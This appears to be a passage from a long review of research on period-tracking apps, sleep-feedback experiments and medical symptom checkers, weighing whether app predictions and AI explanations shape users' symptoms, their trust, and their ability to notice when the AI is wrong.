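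The diarist with PCOS began the study with a "late" period, which at one point was more than a month late. Although she had set both apps to their mode for irregular periods, they still described her as late for most of the study. She felt that the word presented her body as faulty or in need of fixing. Stardust sometimes displayed "This is cycle day 92" instead, and she came to use it much more than Clue. Both wordings indicate how long it has been since her last period, but "late" also compares her with a due date, which means little for someone with unpredictable cycles. After 30 days Stardust dropped the lateness count without explanation, which she welcomed but found confusing. One of Broad's respondents, who felt that doctors overlooked her condition because of her age, was similarly disheartened to see "60 days late".

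Clue's perimenopause mode kept predicting that the fourth diarist's period was "just around the corner", but none came during the study, so she trusted the predictions less. She had technical training in machine learning and had given up trackers before because of wrong predictions, so she was better prepared than most lay users to blame the app. Balance gave the third diarist no predictions, and she felt that it did nothing meaningful with what she logged.

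### Symptoms that follow a prediction

Several of the women Zhou's team interviewed suspected that mood predictions were changing their moods. One compared the predictions to a horoscope. When her app showed ovulation, she became stressed because she expected to feel worse and worse for the next two weeks. Another had noticed the same effect while tracking her cycle with pen and paper, so she avoided the apps' predictive features. Her experience suggests that knowing the day of the cycle can be enough to create the expectation, though an app gives more frequent reminders.

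Three of the four diarists felt something after their app predicted it. The woman with regular cycles repeatedly read that she might have a headache and then got one, either immediately or later that day. The one in perimenopause saw a prediction of cramps and felt them about an hour later. The one with PCOS read in the morning that she would have plenty of energy, and she did.

The three users explained these episodes differently. The first wondered whether the app, after seven years of data, knew her body better than she did, and her trust in it grew. The second thought the app had made her notice a sensation she would otherwise have missed. The third was unsure how accurate the prediction was but thought it had given her a positive nudge. A diary would show a prediction followed by a symptom whether the app had predicted the symptom accurately, drawn the user's attention to it or brought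 it on by suggestion.

Keeping count would not have settled the matter either. Suppose an app predicts headaches on randomly chosen days for a user who would have a headache on 20% of days anyway, and reading the prediction brings on a headache on a quarter of the days that would otherwise have been headache-free. She will then have headaches on 40% of the days with a prediction (the original 20% plus a quarter of the remaining 80%) and on 20% of the other days. The app would look twice as good as guessing, even though it picked the days at random.

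The apps also influenced what the diarists recorded. The first diarist intended to log anxiety, but she chose "obsessive thoughts", which Flo had suggested based on a prediction, because it sounded more neutral. If the app learns from such entries, its own suggestion will become evidence about her. The diarists had also finished the interviews before they began their diaries, so they knew what to look for. The first diarist tried to separate the symptoms that the app might have caused from the rest, but couldn't.

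### Experiments with false feedback

If researchers give people false results at random, any later difference between the groups can't come from the results being true. The clearest experiments of this kind concern sleep.

Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, told 50 students that a new technique could use their pulse, heart rate and brain waves to work out how much of the previous night they had spent in REM sleep, the stage associated with dreaming. They also told them that more REM sleep went with better learning and memory. The students then watched the experimenter calculate a false figure, either 28.7%, described as above average, or 16.2%, described as below. The experimenter added that people judge their own sleep poorly, which encouraged the students to trust the measurement over their own sense of how they had slept.

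The students then took a demanding test in which they heard a digit every 1.6 seconds and had to add each one to the digit before. Those with the good result averaged 34.8 correct answers out of 50, and those with the bad result averaged 22.1. The gap is about 2.1 times the typical spread of scores within the groups (a measure called *d*), which is very large for a few minutes of false information. How deeply the students thought they had slept did not predict their scores. However, the experimenter who gave the test knew which result each student had received.

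In a second experiment, 56 of 114 students received a false result and the rest served as controls. Someone unaware of the hypotheses gave the tests. On the same arithmetic test, *d* fell to about 0.8. It was about 0.6 on a test of listing words that begin with a given letter, but there was no significant effect on matching numbers to symbols or on repeating strings of digits. Draganich and Erdal had expected no effect on repeating digits, since sleep loss rarely affects it. Among the controls, self-rated sleep was not significantly related to test scores, which the researchers took as evidence that students were not simply behaving as they thought the study required. This is weak evidence, because the controls had no assigned result to match. The researchers acknowledge that a bad result might also have lowered motivation or raised anxiety without making anyone more tired.

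*Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues, 2018) was closer to real wearable use. The researchers gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that supposedly measured their sleep. At each person's usual rising time, the watch displayed false feedback, positive for 31 and negative for 32. Participants rated how they felt just before seeing it, at noon, at three in the afternoon and in the evening.

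By evening, the group given negative feedback reported being less alert (*d* = 0.79) and more sleepy and tired (*d* = 0.55) than the group given positive feedback. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.79 means that a randomly chosen person from the positive group would feel more alert than one from the negative group about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if the feedback had no effect. The study had no group without feedback, so the evening difference could come from the positive feedback helping, the negative feedback hurting, or both.

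A participant in Meng's study believed a poor sleep result because they felt very tired that day. If they saw the result first, it may have contributed to the tiredness, which would make the tiredness weaker evidence that the result was right.

The false feedback had no significant effect on a computer test of vigilance (*d* = 0.12). With about 30 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly half a standard deviation either way, so a moderate effect remains possible. Still, Semler and Harvey (2005) note that people with insomnia commonly report poor concentration and other daytime problems that researchers have had difficulty confirming with objective tests. The feedback may have changed how people judged their state more than it changed the state itself.

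*Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* (2020), a small experiment, suggests otherwise. Researchers let 16 healthy people sleep for up to eight hours one night and five the next, and altered clocks to mislead some of them about how long they had slept. People reacted more slowly after an eight-hour night when they believed it had been five, and faster after a five-hour night when they believed it had been eight. The researchers had not fixed their outcomes and analyses in advance, and they call for further studies to confirm the results. The evidence that false beliefs about sleep change performance is therefore weaker than the evidence that they change how people feel.

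One false score may also have very little effect. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) asked 54 self-described good sleepers to keep sleep diaries. After a week, they emailed each person a made-up score, either 92 out of 100 with a smiling face or 22 out of 100 with an unhappy one. Among the 46 people with complete data, the bad score did not significantly increase racing thoughts at bedtime or worsen the sleep they reported over the following week.

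This null result does not contradict the insomnia experiment, because Robson and colleagues measured how people slept on the following nights, not how tired they felt during the day. Their participants also saw only one score, supposedly calculated from their own diary entries, and the researchers couldn't tell how long anyone looked at it. A wearable shows a new score every morning, and people with insomnia may take a bad one more seriously.

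Feedback about emotions is closer to what period trackers predict. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) surveyed 188 people, many of whom expected automatic stress and emotion trackers to measure their emotions objectively. Someone with that expectation has a reason to believe the tracker over their own feeling when the two disagree. The accuracy ratings in the mood meter pilot by Springer and colleagues don't show whether the random gauge changed anyone's emotions. None of these studies gave participants false predictions about their menstrual cycles, so the headaches and cramps in the diaries could still have come from suggestion, closer attention or an accurate app.

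## Do explanations raise users' trust?

To test whether explanations raise trust, researchers randomly assign people to versions of an app with different explanations or none. Interviews can show that people trust an app nobody has explained to them, but not whether an explanation would have made them trust it more. In these experiments, explanations have sometimes raised trust a little but have often made no measurable difference. In one large experiment, people trusted a weak model less the more they learned about it.

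App makers and users also want different things from an explanation. Woodcock and colleagues point out that a symptom checker reduces the burden on clinics only if users trust it enough to follow its advice, whereas users want to know what is causing their symptoms. An explanation can therefore serve the company by persuading users to follow the advice, without answering their question.

### One sentence after a diagnosis

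Woodcock's team tested input influence and social proof, the two kinds of explanation common in commercial symptom checkers, along with counterfactual explanations. They expected people to prefer the counterfactual ones because these are closest to ordinary conversation.

They showed 750 healthy people in the UK a three-minute video of a text chatbot asking about someone's head pain. In about half of the videos, the diagnosis was migraine, which affects one person in seven. In the rest, it was temporal arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries at the temples that is rare even among people over 50. They randomly assigned each participant one of four endings. The input-influence and social-proof endings began with "I think this because" and continued as shown in the table.

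| Ending | Migraine | Temporal arteritis |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | "you have a headache that came on slowly and you feel nauseous" | "severe head pain in the side of your temples", plus a painful scalp and jaw |
| Social proof | "8,217 people with your symptoms were diagnosed with a Migraine" | The same sentence and number, with "Temporal Arteritis" |
| Counterfactual | "If you didn't feel sick", the suggestion would have been a tension headache | "If your scalp and jaw didn't hurt", the suggestion would have been migraine |
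| No explanation | No statement | No statement |

Participants then answered 12 questions about their trust in the output, willingness to act on it, satisfaction and understanding. The team grouped questions that people tended to answer similarly, which produced one score for trust and another for understanding. The migraine answers also produced a score for depth, meaning how rich the information seemed.

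For migraine, the type of explanation had no significant effect on these scores (*P* = .65). If the wording made no difference, chance alone would still produce differences at least this large about 65% of the time. For temporal arteritis, the figure was 9% (*P* = .09), closer to the usual 5% threshold but still above it. In separate tests, the type of explanation also had no significant effect on faith (*P* = .27) or comprehension (*P* = .11).

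In their abstract, however, Woodcock's team write that where people need more information, "different explanation types engender significantly different levels of trust". In the body of the paper, they call the result marginal and say there was no clear effect. They argue that it is probably real because of another set of comparisons, in which they kept the explanation the same and varied the illness. But those comparisons can only show that people respond differently to migraine and temporal arteritis, not to the four endings, so the experiment does not support the claim in the abstract.

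The experiment could still have missed a small benefit from explanations. The team wanted to detect differences of about 0.2 standard deviations and aimed for 200 people per type of explanation, but analysing each illness separately left fewer than 100 in each group. With groups of that size, two groups would have to differ by about 0.4 standard deviations to have a four-in-five chance of producing a significant result.

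The comparison group saw no explanation, but they watched three minutes of questions about symptoms and then read a description of the illness. Woodcock's team suspect that many took this as an explanation. If so, the experiment measured the effect of adding one sentence to an explanation people already had.

All the participants were healthy people watching someone else's consultation. The team chose this design because no symptom checker is accurate enough to test safely on unsupervised patients. But someone who is in pain or frightened might read the same explanation differently.

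### The illness mattered more than the wording

When Woodcock's team compared the two illnesses within each type of ending, the scores differed significantly for input influence (*P* = .001), social proof (*P* = .049) and no explanation (*P* = .006), but not quite for the counterfactual (*P* = .053). The team concludes that the illness is a primary factor in whether people trust an explanation.

The result for the group without an explanation complicates that conclusion. These people had no explanation to trust or distrust, yet their comprehension scores were a little under half a standard deviation higher for migraine than for temporal arteritis, presumably because they already knew something about migraine. At least part of the effect must therefore come from the illness itself.

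By contrast, faith in the input-influence explanation was higher for temporal arteritis, although the difference was just short of significance (*P* = .053). Woodcock's team suggest this was because the symptoms listed in the explanation were more distinctive. Most people have heard of fewer illnesses that cause a painful scalp and jaw than illnesses that cause a headache and nausea. If the team are right, listing the main symptoms should persuade users whose symptoms are unusual but do little for those with a common symptom such as a headache.

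These scores can't be used to rank the four endings, because the team calculated them separately for each type of ending, which sets the average for every type at zero.

### What the word "AI" does on its own

An app that explains its predictions often mentions AI too, so some of the apparent effect of an explanation may come from the technical vocabulary. To separate the two effects, Costa Figueiredo, Ankrah and colleagues built three versions of a fictional fertility app called Kaya for *Powered by AI* (2023). The plain version neither mentioned AI nor explained its predictions. The AI-worded version used the terms "smart algorithms", "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" but explained nothing. The explained version kept those terms and told users which data the app used and how it started making predictions.

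In June 2022, 298 people in the US who had, or used to have, menstrual cycles each tried one version. They spent about six minutes reading its app store page, entering made-up data and looking at a calendar and a temperature graph. After rating it, they saw the app store page of another version and compared the two.

The AI wording alone raised the accuracy people expected of the ovulation and fertile window predictions (*P* = .007), but the increase for period dates was only marginal (*P* = .061). People expected the explained version to be more accurate than the plain one for both types of prediction. Compared with the AI-worded version, its advantage was marginal for period dates (*P* = .054), and the team report no significant advantage for ovulation. Much of the increase in expected accuracy therefore seems to have come from a few technical terms.

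Those terms did not describe how well the app worked, and every version showed the same fictitious 28-day cycle. One participant trusted Kaya because it "uses AI which is scientific". Another, whose earlier trackers had been fairly accurate without advertising AI, assumed Kaya would be even better. But the effect was small. Which version people saw accounted for about 4% of the variation in expected accuracy, while the order in which they saw the two apps accounted for 7% to 8%.

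The results for trust differed from those for expected accuracy. Costa Figueiredo and colleagues analysed trust separately for people whose main goal was to track periods (198 people), to conceive (43) or to avoid pregnancy (52). The descriptions had a significant effect only among those avoiding pregnancy (*P* = .018). This group trusted the AI-worded version more than the plain one (*P* = .026). They also trusted the explained version more than the plain one, but that difference was only marginally significant (*P* = .061). Trust did not differ significantly between the AI-worded and explained versions, so adding an explanation had no clear effect.

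This finding is based on about 17 people per version. It is also one of three tests, and running several tests makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1.7% here. The finding's p-value is 1.8%, slightly above that.

Even the people who gave the AI-worded version higher ratings generally said they wouldn't rely on it as their only protection. One participant wrote, "I would never trust an app for that." Others would use it alongside another method.

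The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the calendar, which was different in the explained version. The other versions marked a single ovulation day, while this one showed uncertainty with a colour gradient around ovulation and dashed lines around the fertile window. If the explanation raised trust and the display of uncertainty lowered it, the two effects could have partly cancelled out.

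People did prefer the explained version when they could compare it with another. They were more willing to download it than either of the other versions, and those trying to conceive or to avoid pregnancy were more willing to use it than the plain one. The researchers analysed these answers for both apps each person saw, but asked about trust only for the version that person had tried. Someone who has downloaded only one tracker may never notice a missing explanation that would be obvious in a side-by-side comparison.

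Some people found the AI wording impersonal or clinical, and one called it "intimidating and creepy" for something that held personal information. Some thought the plain version "warmer" and assumed it used only their own data, though this wasn't in its description. These complaints came up mostly when people compared the two versions, and less often once the AI terms came with an explanation.

### Explanations within the conversation

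Symptom checkers ask questions one at a time, so they can give explanations along the way. For *Exploring and Promoting Diagnostic Transparency and Explainability in Online Symptom Checkers*, Tsai, You and colleagues (2021) first interviewed 25 users of these apps. According to Penn State's announcement of the research, *Explanations in online symptom checkers could improve user trust*, users were often confused about why the chatbots asked certain questions and which answers had led to the result. One complained that an app reported only how many people might have a condition (in effect, social proof) and wanted to see "which answers I gave have led me to this diagnosis" (input influence).

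Tsai's team then built a COVID-19 symptom checker with three styles of explanation. A rationale appeared after each question, a summary showed how the user's answers led to the advice, and an example described a patient who had given the same answers and received the same advice. Twenty people tried the checker in a laboratory.

The abstract reports that explanations significantly improved the user experience "in multiple aspects", without singling out trust. In the announcement, Tsai adds that users were more confident in the checker's accuracy. The study had 20 participants, so the result is encouraging for a prototype but a weak basis for estimating how much trust an explanation adds. Some explanations also told users when a suggestion came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Naming an official body may raise trust even in people who ignore the reasoning.

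Sun and Sundar (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Interactive Dialogue in Improving User Control*, tested whether letting users choose what to read helps. They randomly assigned 152 people to one of three versions of a text chatbot that assessed anxiety. One let users pick which parts of the explanation to open in a dialogue, another showed all the explanations at once, and a control version offered none.

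Sun and Sundar found that people who used the dialogue thought the system was more transparent and had more affective trust in it, meaning trust based on feeling rather than on a judgement of competence. They also understood it better. According to *Interactivity improves transparency, deepens trust in AI symptom checkers* (Swayne, 2022), a Penn State report on the experiment, the researchers tested actual knowledge with a five-question quiz about how the checker determined anxiety levels, and the dialogue group answered significantly more questions correctly than people who saw the static text.

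The gain in knowledge matters because a persuasive explanation could raise trust without teaching users anything. But these results don't show that the explanations raised trust. People in the dialogue group could also steer the conversation, and a chatbot that responds to users may seem more trustworthy whatever it tells them. Sundar's account supports this reading. He told Swayne that a dialogue puts users "in the driver's seat", while a prepared text resembles a legal disclosure and inspires less trust. A version that let people steer a conversation about something else would help separate the two effects.

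Participants also wanted to learn different things. A static page has to cover all of these, and Sun thinks some readers feel overwhelmed and skip the whole page.

### Reasons or a track record

Users deciding whether to trust a prediction may care less about its reasons than about how often the model is right. *Effect of AI Explanations on Human Perceptions of Patient-Facing AI-Powered Healthcare Systems* (Zhang, Genc and colleagues, 2021) examined both in an experiment with 3,423 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants read a radiology report and classified it as normal or abnormal with help from an AI tool. The researchers formed four groups by varying how fully the tool explained its prediction and whether the model performed well or poorly.

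Information about the model's performance raised trust and made the output seem more useful. Reasons for the individual prediction made it easier to understand but did not necessarily raise trust. People can understand an explanation and still not know whether to believe the result. The groups averaged over 800 people, so small samples are less likely to explain the lack of a clear rise in trust here than in Woodcock's experiment.

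When the model performed poorly, people trusted it less the more the tool disclosed. A company that measures explanations by how much trust they add would count that as a failure, but lower trust may be appropriate when the model is weak. The effect of an explanation also depended on whether the prediction was correct and whether the participant agreed with it. However, the participants were paid to read a report that was not about them, and a patient with an abnormal scan has much more reason to study an explanation closely.

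Zhang's result suggests a different interpretation of the AI wording in the Kaya experiment. When an app gives no accuracy figures, users have to guess how accurate it is, and they can base that guess on terms such as "machine learning". A published accuracy figure could give them actual evidence, though it would also reveal which apps are less accurate.

### The form of the explanation and the doctor's opinion

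Counterfactual explanations did better in *User Trust Towards an AI-Assisted Healthcare Decision Support System* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) than in Woodcock's experiment. Twenty university students read invented health information about patients with chronic diseases and decided whether to follow an AI system's advice on doses. The system explained its advice with plain sentences, a counterfactual, a similar case or a probability. Sometimes a medical expert supported or opposed the advice, and sometimes no expert gave an opinion. Every student made three decisions under each of the 12 combinations of explanation and expert opinion.

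Average trust was 5.60 with a counterfactual and 5.03 with plain sentences, the only significant difference between the formats. Students also took longer to decide with a counterfactual (9.5 seconds against 6.8), perhaps because it made them think harder. The content of the counterfactuals may have mattered as much as their form, because they described unwelcome outcomes, such as needing more medication after ignoring instructions on self-care, and such a warning could be persuasive in any format. The study also had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show that any of the four formats raised trust above the level for advice alone.

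The doctor's expert opinion had a larger effect on what students did. They followed the system's advice 96% of the time when an expert supported it, 76% when there was no expert and 64% when an expert disagreed. The explanation's format significantly affected how often they followed the advice only when there was no expert opinion. This is consistent with the interviews by Ryan and colleagues, in which users said a physician's recommendation would make them trust an app more.

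Woodcock and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may not have stood out in their experiment because much of the research that recommends them has expert users in mind. A doctor who reads that, without the jaw pain, the diagnosis would have been migraine can rule out other serious causes of jaw pain herself, but most lay users can't. Newer evidence also suggests that results from professionals may not apply to the public. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* article on AI diagnosis of skin conditions reports that explainable AI affected clinicians and lay people differently.

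### When an explanation makes a difference

An average of these results would mean little, because the researchers measured different things as "trust" and Tao's team compared explanations only with each other. The circumstances in which people responded to an explanation are more informative.

Woodcock's team interpret their results with information gap theory, according to which people become curious and look for an explanation only once they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Participants who heard about a slow headache and nausea probably thought of migraine before the chatbot suggested it, so they had no gap for an explanation to fill. Temporal arteritis was unfamiliar to most participants and should have opened a wide gap, but the explanations still had no clear effect.

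The team think that the single sentence was too little to close that gap. People give a cause less credit when they can think of other causes of the same effect, which psychologists call causal discounting. A viewer who heard about head and jaw pain might have wondered about a stroke, and none of the endings mentioned strokes. Of the 195 participants who left comments, 59 feared the chatbot had missed something more serious.

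In an older experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, which Woodcock's team describe, people were told about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant, which covered all three symptoms, to a separate cause for each. But the woman might fear that she has a thyroid disorder, and believe that it would also explain all her symptoms. Telling her that pregnancy fits them won't reassure her unless she also learns why a thyroid disorder is less likely. The chatbots that Woodcock's team surveyed could not know which illness a user had in mind.

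The account is plausible, but the experiment tests it only weakly. A result of .09 for one illness and .65 for the other doesn't establish that explanations matter more for the unfamiliar one, and the paper reports no direct test of whether the effect differs between the two. About 90% of participants also thought temporal arteritis moderately or very serious, compared with 30% for migraine, so any greater interest in an explanation could have come from fear rather than unfamiliarity.

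The Kaya experiment is better suited to examining the effect of stakes, because the app made the same predictions whatever the user wanted them for. Participants saw little harm in a wrong period date, and the description of the app had no significant effect on trust among those tracking periods. It had a significant effect among those avoiding pregnancy, for whom a mistake could change their lives. But the researchers couldn't assign goals at random, and the clearest effect came from the AI wording. High stakes may make people pay more attention to how an app is described without making them more responsive to the reasons given for its predictions.

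The best evidence concerns AI systems that surprise their users. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021), 80 students played patients with abdominal pain, diarrhoea, fatigue and joint pain. They consulted an invented system called MediBot over six simulated weeks, which took about 20 minutes. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause. The patient improved briefly and then got worse, and MediBot correctly changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease.

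One group received no explanation. Another began with a tutorial on how MediBot worked, including a case in which its first diagnosis was wrong. Each week, a third group saw a bar chart of the likelihood of each disease and a written reason for the current diagnosis. The weekly explanations helped most around the change of diagnosis, when they largely prevented the drop in satisfaction seen in the other groups. Trust was also somewhat higher in the third group, but the size of this difference did not vary significantly from week to week.

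Although the tutorial had warned students that MediBot might make a mistake, it did not improve how they felt about the system when the mistake came. But at the end, students who had seen the tutorial understood better than the control group why MediBot had changed its prediction.

A second experiment with 113 students showed more clearly that timing matters for trust. The story was similar, with an extra mistake at the start, and the explanations gave written reasons alone, with charts, or with examples of earlier patients. In the first two weeks, trust did not differ significantly between the groups. In the middle weeks, when the diagnosis was in doubt, students who saw charts or examples trusted MediBot more than those who saw no explanation. By the last two weeks, when the diagnosis was correct, the difference had disappeared.

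The students were playing a role for course credit, and real patients who had spent weeks on the wrong diet might be less forgiving. The explanations mainly kept trust from falling and did not raise it above its starting level. Written reasons alone did not reliably prevent a fall, since trust was not significantly higher with them than with no explanation at any stage. However, each group had fewer than 30 students, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

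## Do explanations help users notice when the app is wrong?

A user who trusts an app more after reading an explanation may have learned when to rely on it, or she may just follow it more often, including when it is wrong. Her answers to a trust questionnaire could be the same either way. Woodcock and colleagues' symptom-checker experiment and the experiment on the fertility app Kaya both relied on trust ratings, so neither can show whether explanations helped users spot mistakes.

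People can give similar ratings to answers that differ greatly in quality. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), people rated medical answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and were similarly willing to act on them.

### Counting what people follow

A better method is to give people both correct and incorrect advice and compare how often they follow each. An explanation helps them notice errors if it widens the gap between the two rates.

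Suppose an app advises a user on 100 choices, each between two options, and 80 of its recommendations are right. An explanation makes her 15 percentage points more likely to follow a recommendation, whether it is right or wrong.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 56 of 80 (70%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Incorrect advice followed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
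| Gap between the rates | 30 points | 30 points |
| Right decisions overall | 68 of 100 | 77 of 100 |

With the explanation, she makes nine more right decisions because she follows the app more often and it is usually right, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad. If her habits stayed the same and the app were right only half the time, she would make 65 right decisions with or without the explanation. If it were right 40 times in 100, she would make three fewer right decisions with the explanation than without it. A rise in average accuracy therefore does not prove that people have learned to notice errors.

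*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports how often community health workers in India followed a chatbot's answers. In scenarios with little ambiguity, they followed 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the incorrect ones. They had some ability to tell the two apart, but still followed more than half of the incorrect answers. Because they work in health, they aren't strictly lay users.

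### Lay people and a fluent explanation

The *Nature Medicine* article on skin conditions mentioned earlier tested explanations with this kind of comparison. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes an experiment with 623 people who had no medical background. Each person decided whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They judged every photograph once with an AI model's prediction and once without. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two.

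Xu's team randomly assigned people to one of four displays. The simplest showed the prediction and the model's confidence. The others showed a heat map of the areas that contributed to the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. The table shows how much accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points.

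| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation led to the highest accuracy overall but reduced accuracy the most when the AI was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, the changes in accuracy also show how much more often people agreed with the AI. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised agreement by 4.8 points when the AI was right and by 6.5 points when it was wrong. This is close to the invented example, in which people rely on the AI more whether it is right or wrong and their judgement does not change.

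The overall gain depended on a model that was right 83% of the time. If people reacted the same way to a weaker model, the written explanation would do worse than the prediction alone once accuracy fell below about 58%, where the extra 4.8 and 6.5 points cancel out.

The evidence that written explanations are worse than the other formats is weaker than the evidence that people follow a wrong AI. Each person saw only two wrong predictions, so there were roughly 310 such decisions per display. The drop was significantly larger with written explanations than with the bare prediction (*P* = .035). But the displays did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in the share of people who were never right when the AI was wrong.

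People also had trouble judging the explanations themselves. Three dermatologists rated the quality of each explanation. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was more noticeable among the low-quality explanations. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the match between people's confidence and their accuracy.

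One photograph showed an unusual but harmless mole that the model had called melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so a reader who looks back at the photograph may well see it and feel that she has checked the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found few invented signs in the explanations. The usual error was treating an unclear feature as if it clearly met the criteria for the disease, which takes training to notice. *What's the Difference?* (2026) points out that lay users have little independent basis for checking a medical recommendation.

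### Were the physicians really immune?

Xu's team gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible skin conditions from a photograph. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, though the difference between the two was not significant. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy.

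The written explanations improved the physicians' sense of when they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) takes this as a sign that explanations may help people who know enough to criticise them. Xu told Columbia University that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but that it may become part of the evidence that convinces less experienced users.

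The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because physicians who are right about one time in nine can't become much less accurate. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one has followed bad advice, but her score stays the same. The 320 medical students who did the same task make a fairer comparison, and they relied on the AI more than the physicians did. But Xu's team counted people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and less skilled people will meet that definition more often even if they ignore the AI. Physicians were more likely to defer when they read the written explanation before making up their own minds.

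Other studies of professionals give mixed results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had answered wrongly accepted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But when they had answered correctly and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

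By contrast, Spitzer (2026) reports that step-by-step explanations made physicians' diagnoses 7.2% more accurate than a language model's answer alone. Some explanations evidently help some experts correct a model, but a citation can make even those experts more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### Insulin advice that people could have corrected

Lay people might do better if they had a chance to learn where a system goes wrong. In an experiment by van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021), 45 people in the Netherlands played someone with type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, they chose a higher or lower insulin dose than usual, with advice from an invented system that was right two-thirds of the time. One group got only the advice, another also got a rule that explained it, and a third got the advice with an example of a comparable situation.

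In 18 practice rounds, the researchers told participants after each decision whether it was correct. The system's mistakes followed a pattern that participants could in principle have learned. For example, it treated exercise as a reason for a lower dose only above 20 minutes, although the correct threshold was 17. The rules gave the system's thresholds, so participants who had noticed the error during the practice rounds could have recognised it again.

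In the 30 test rounds, both groups with explanations followed the advice significantly more often than the group without them. Their decisions were slightly better, but the difference was not significant (*P* = .19). If the explanations had led people to follow more of the correct advice and no more of the wrong advice, the number of correct decisions would have risen as much as the number of times people followed the advice. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in decisions.

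A separate experiment tested how well another 45 people understood the system. Those who saw rules were better at naming the factor behind a piece of advice, but no better at predicting the advice in a new situation. They also felt they understood the system better, but across all participants, self-rated understanding was unrelated to performance on either test. Similarly, in the first experiment, people's belief that they could tell good advice from bad did not predict how many right decisions they made. A questionnaire on understanding would have been as misleading as one on trust.

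None of the participants had diabetes. People who have injected insulin for years can compare the advice with their own experience. This may help them catch errors, or it may make them overconfident.

### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation can persuade people even when it tells them nothing. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took this idea from an older experiment at a library photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first with a few pages without giving a reason, 60% of people agreed. When the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, almost the same as with a real reason.

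Eiband's team had 30 people use a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations and ten saw real ones, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was. The other ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

The groups rated their trust in the algorithm and its recommendations on a five-point scale. The median rating was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty explanations and 5 with real ones. Empty and real explanations scored the same on most of the other questions about trust, and people were about equally satisfied with the scope and content of both.

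For lunch, the app recommended the salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. If the empty explanations made no difference, a split as uneven as none against four would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The explanation for the salad was also not quite empty, because it included a promise of "the best result", with the algorithm's calculation as the pseudo-reason. Some people may have responded to the promise instead of the pseudo-reason. All 30 participants had a background in IT, so a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference. Choosing a salad is also much less risky than missing an illness.

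People do reject some explanations. In an image-recognition experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, 2019) found that explanations that made little sense to humans led people to underestimate the system's accuracy. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that neither good nor random explanations persuaded people to trust a classifier that was right only 3% of the time. When the classifier was right 76% of the time, nonsensical explanations produced the most mistrust.

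These results fit with Eiband's if people judge an explanation by whether it sounds reasonable. A random explanation doesn't sound reasonable, but an empty sentence about "the algorithm" contains nothing to object to, and a fluent description of an irregular border sounds like something a doctor would say.

### Wrong chatbots and missing feedback

Conversations with a chatbot might give users more chances to notice errors, since they can hear its arguments and ask questions. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability. People first answered on their own, then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the early conversations, the model always argued for the right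 answer with some people and for a wrong answer with others.

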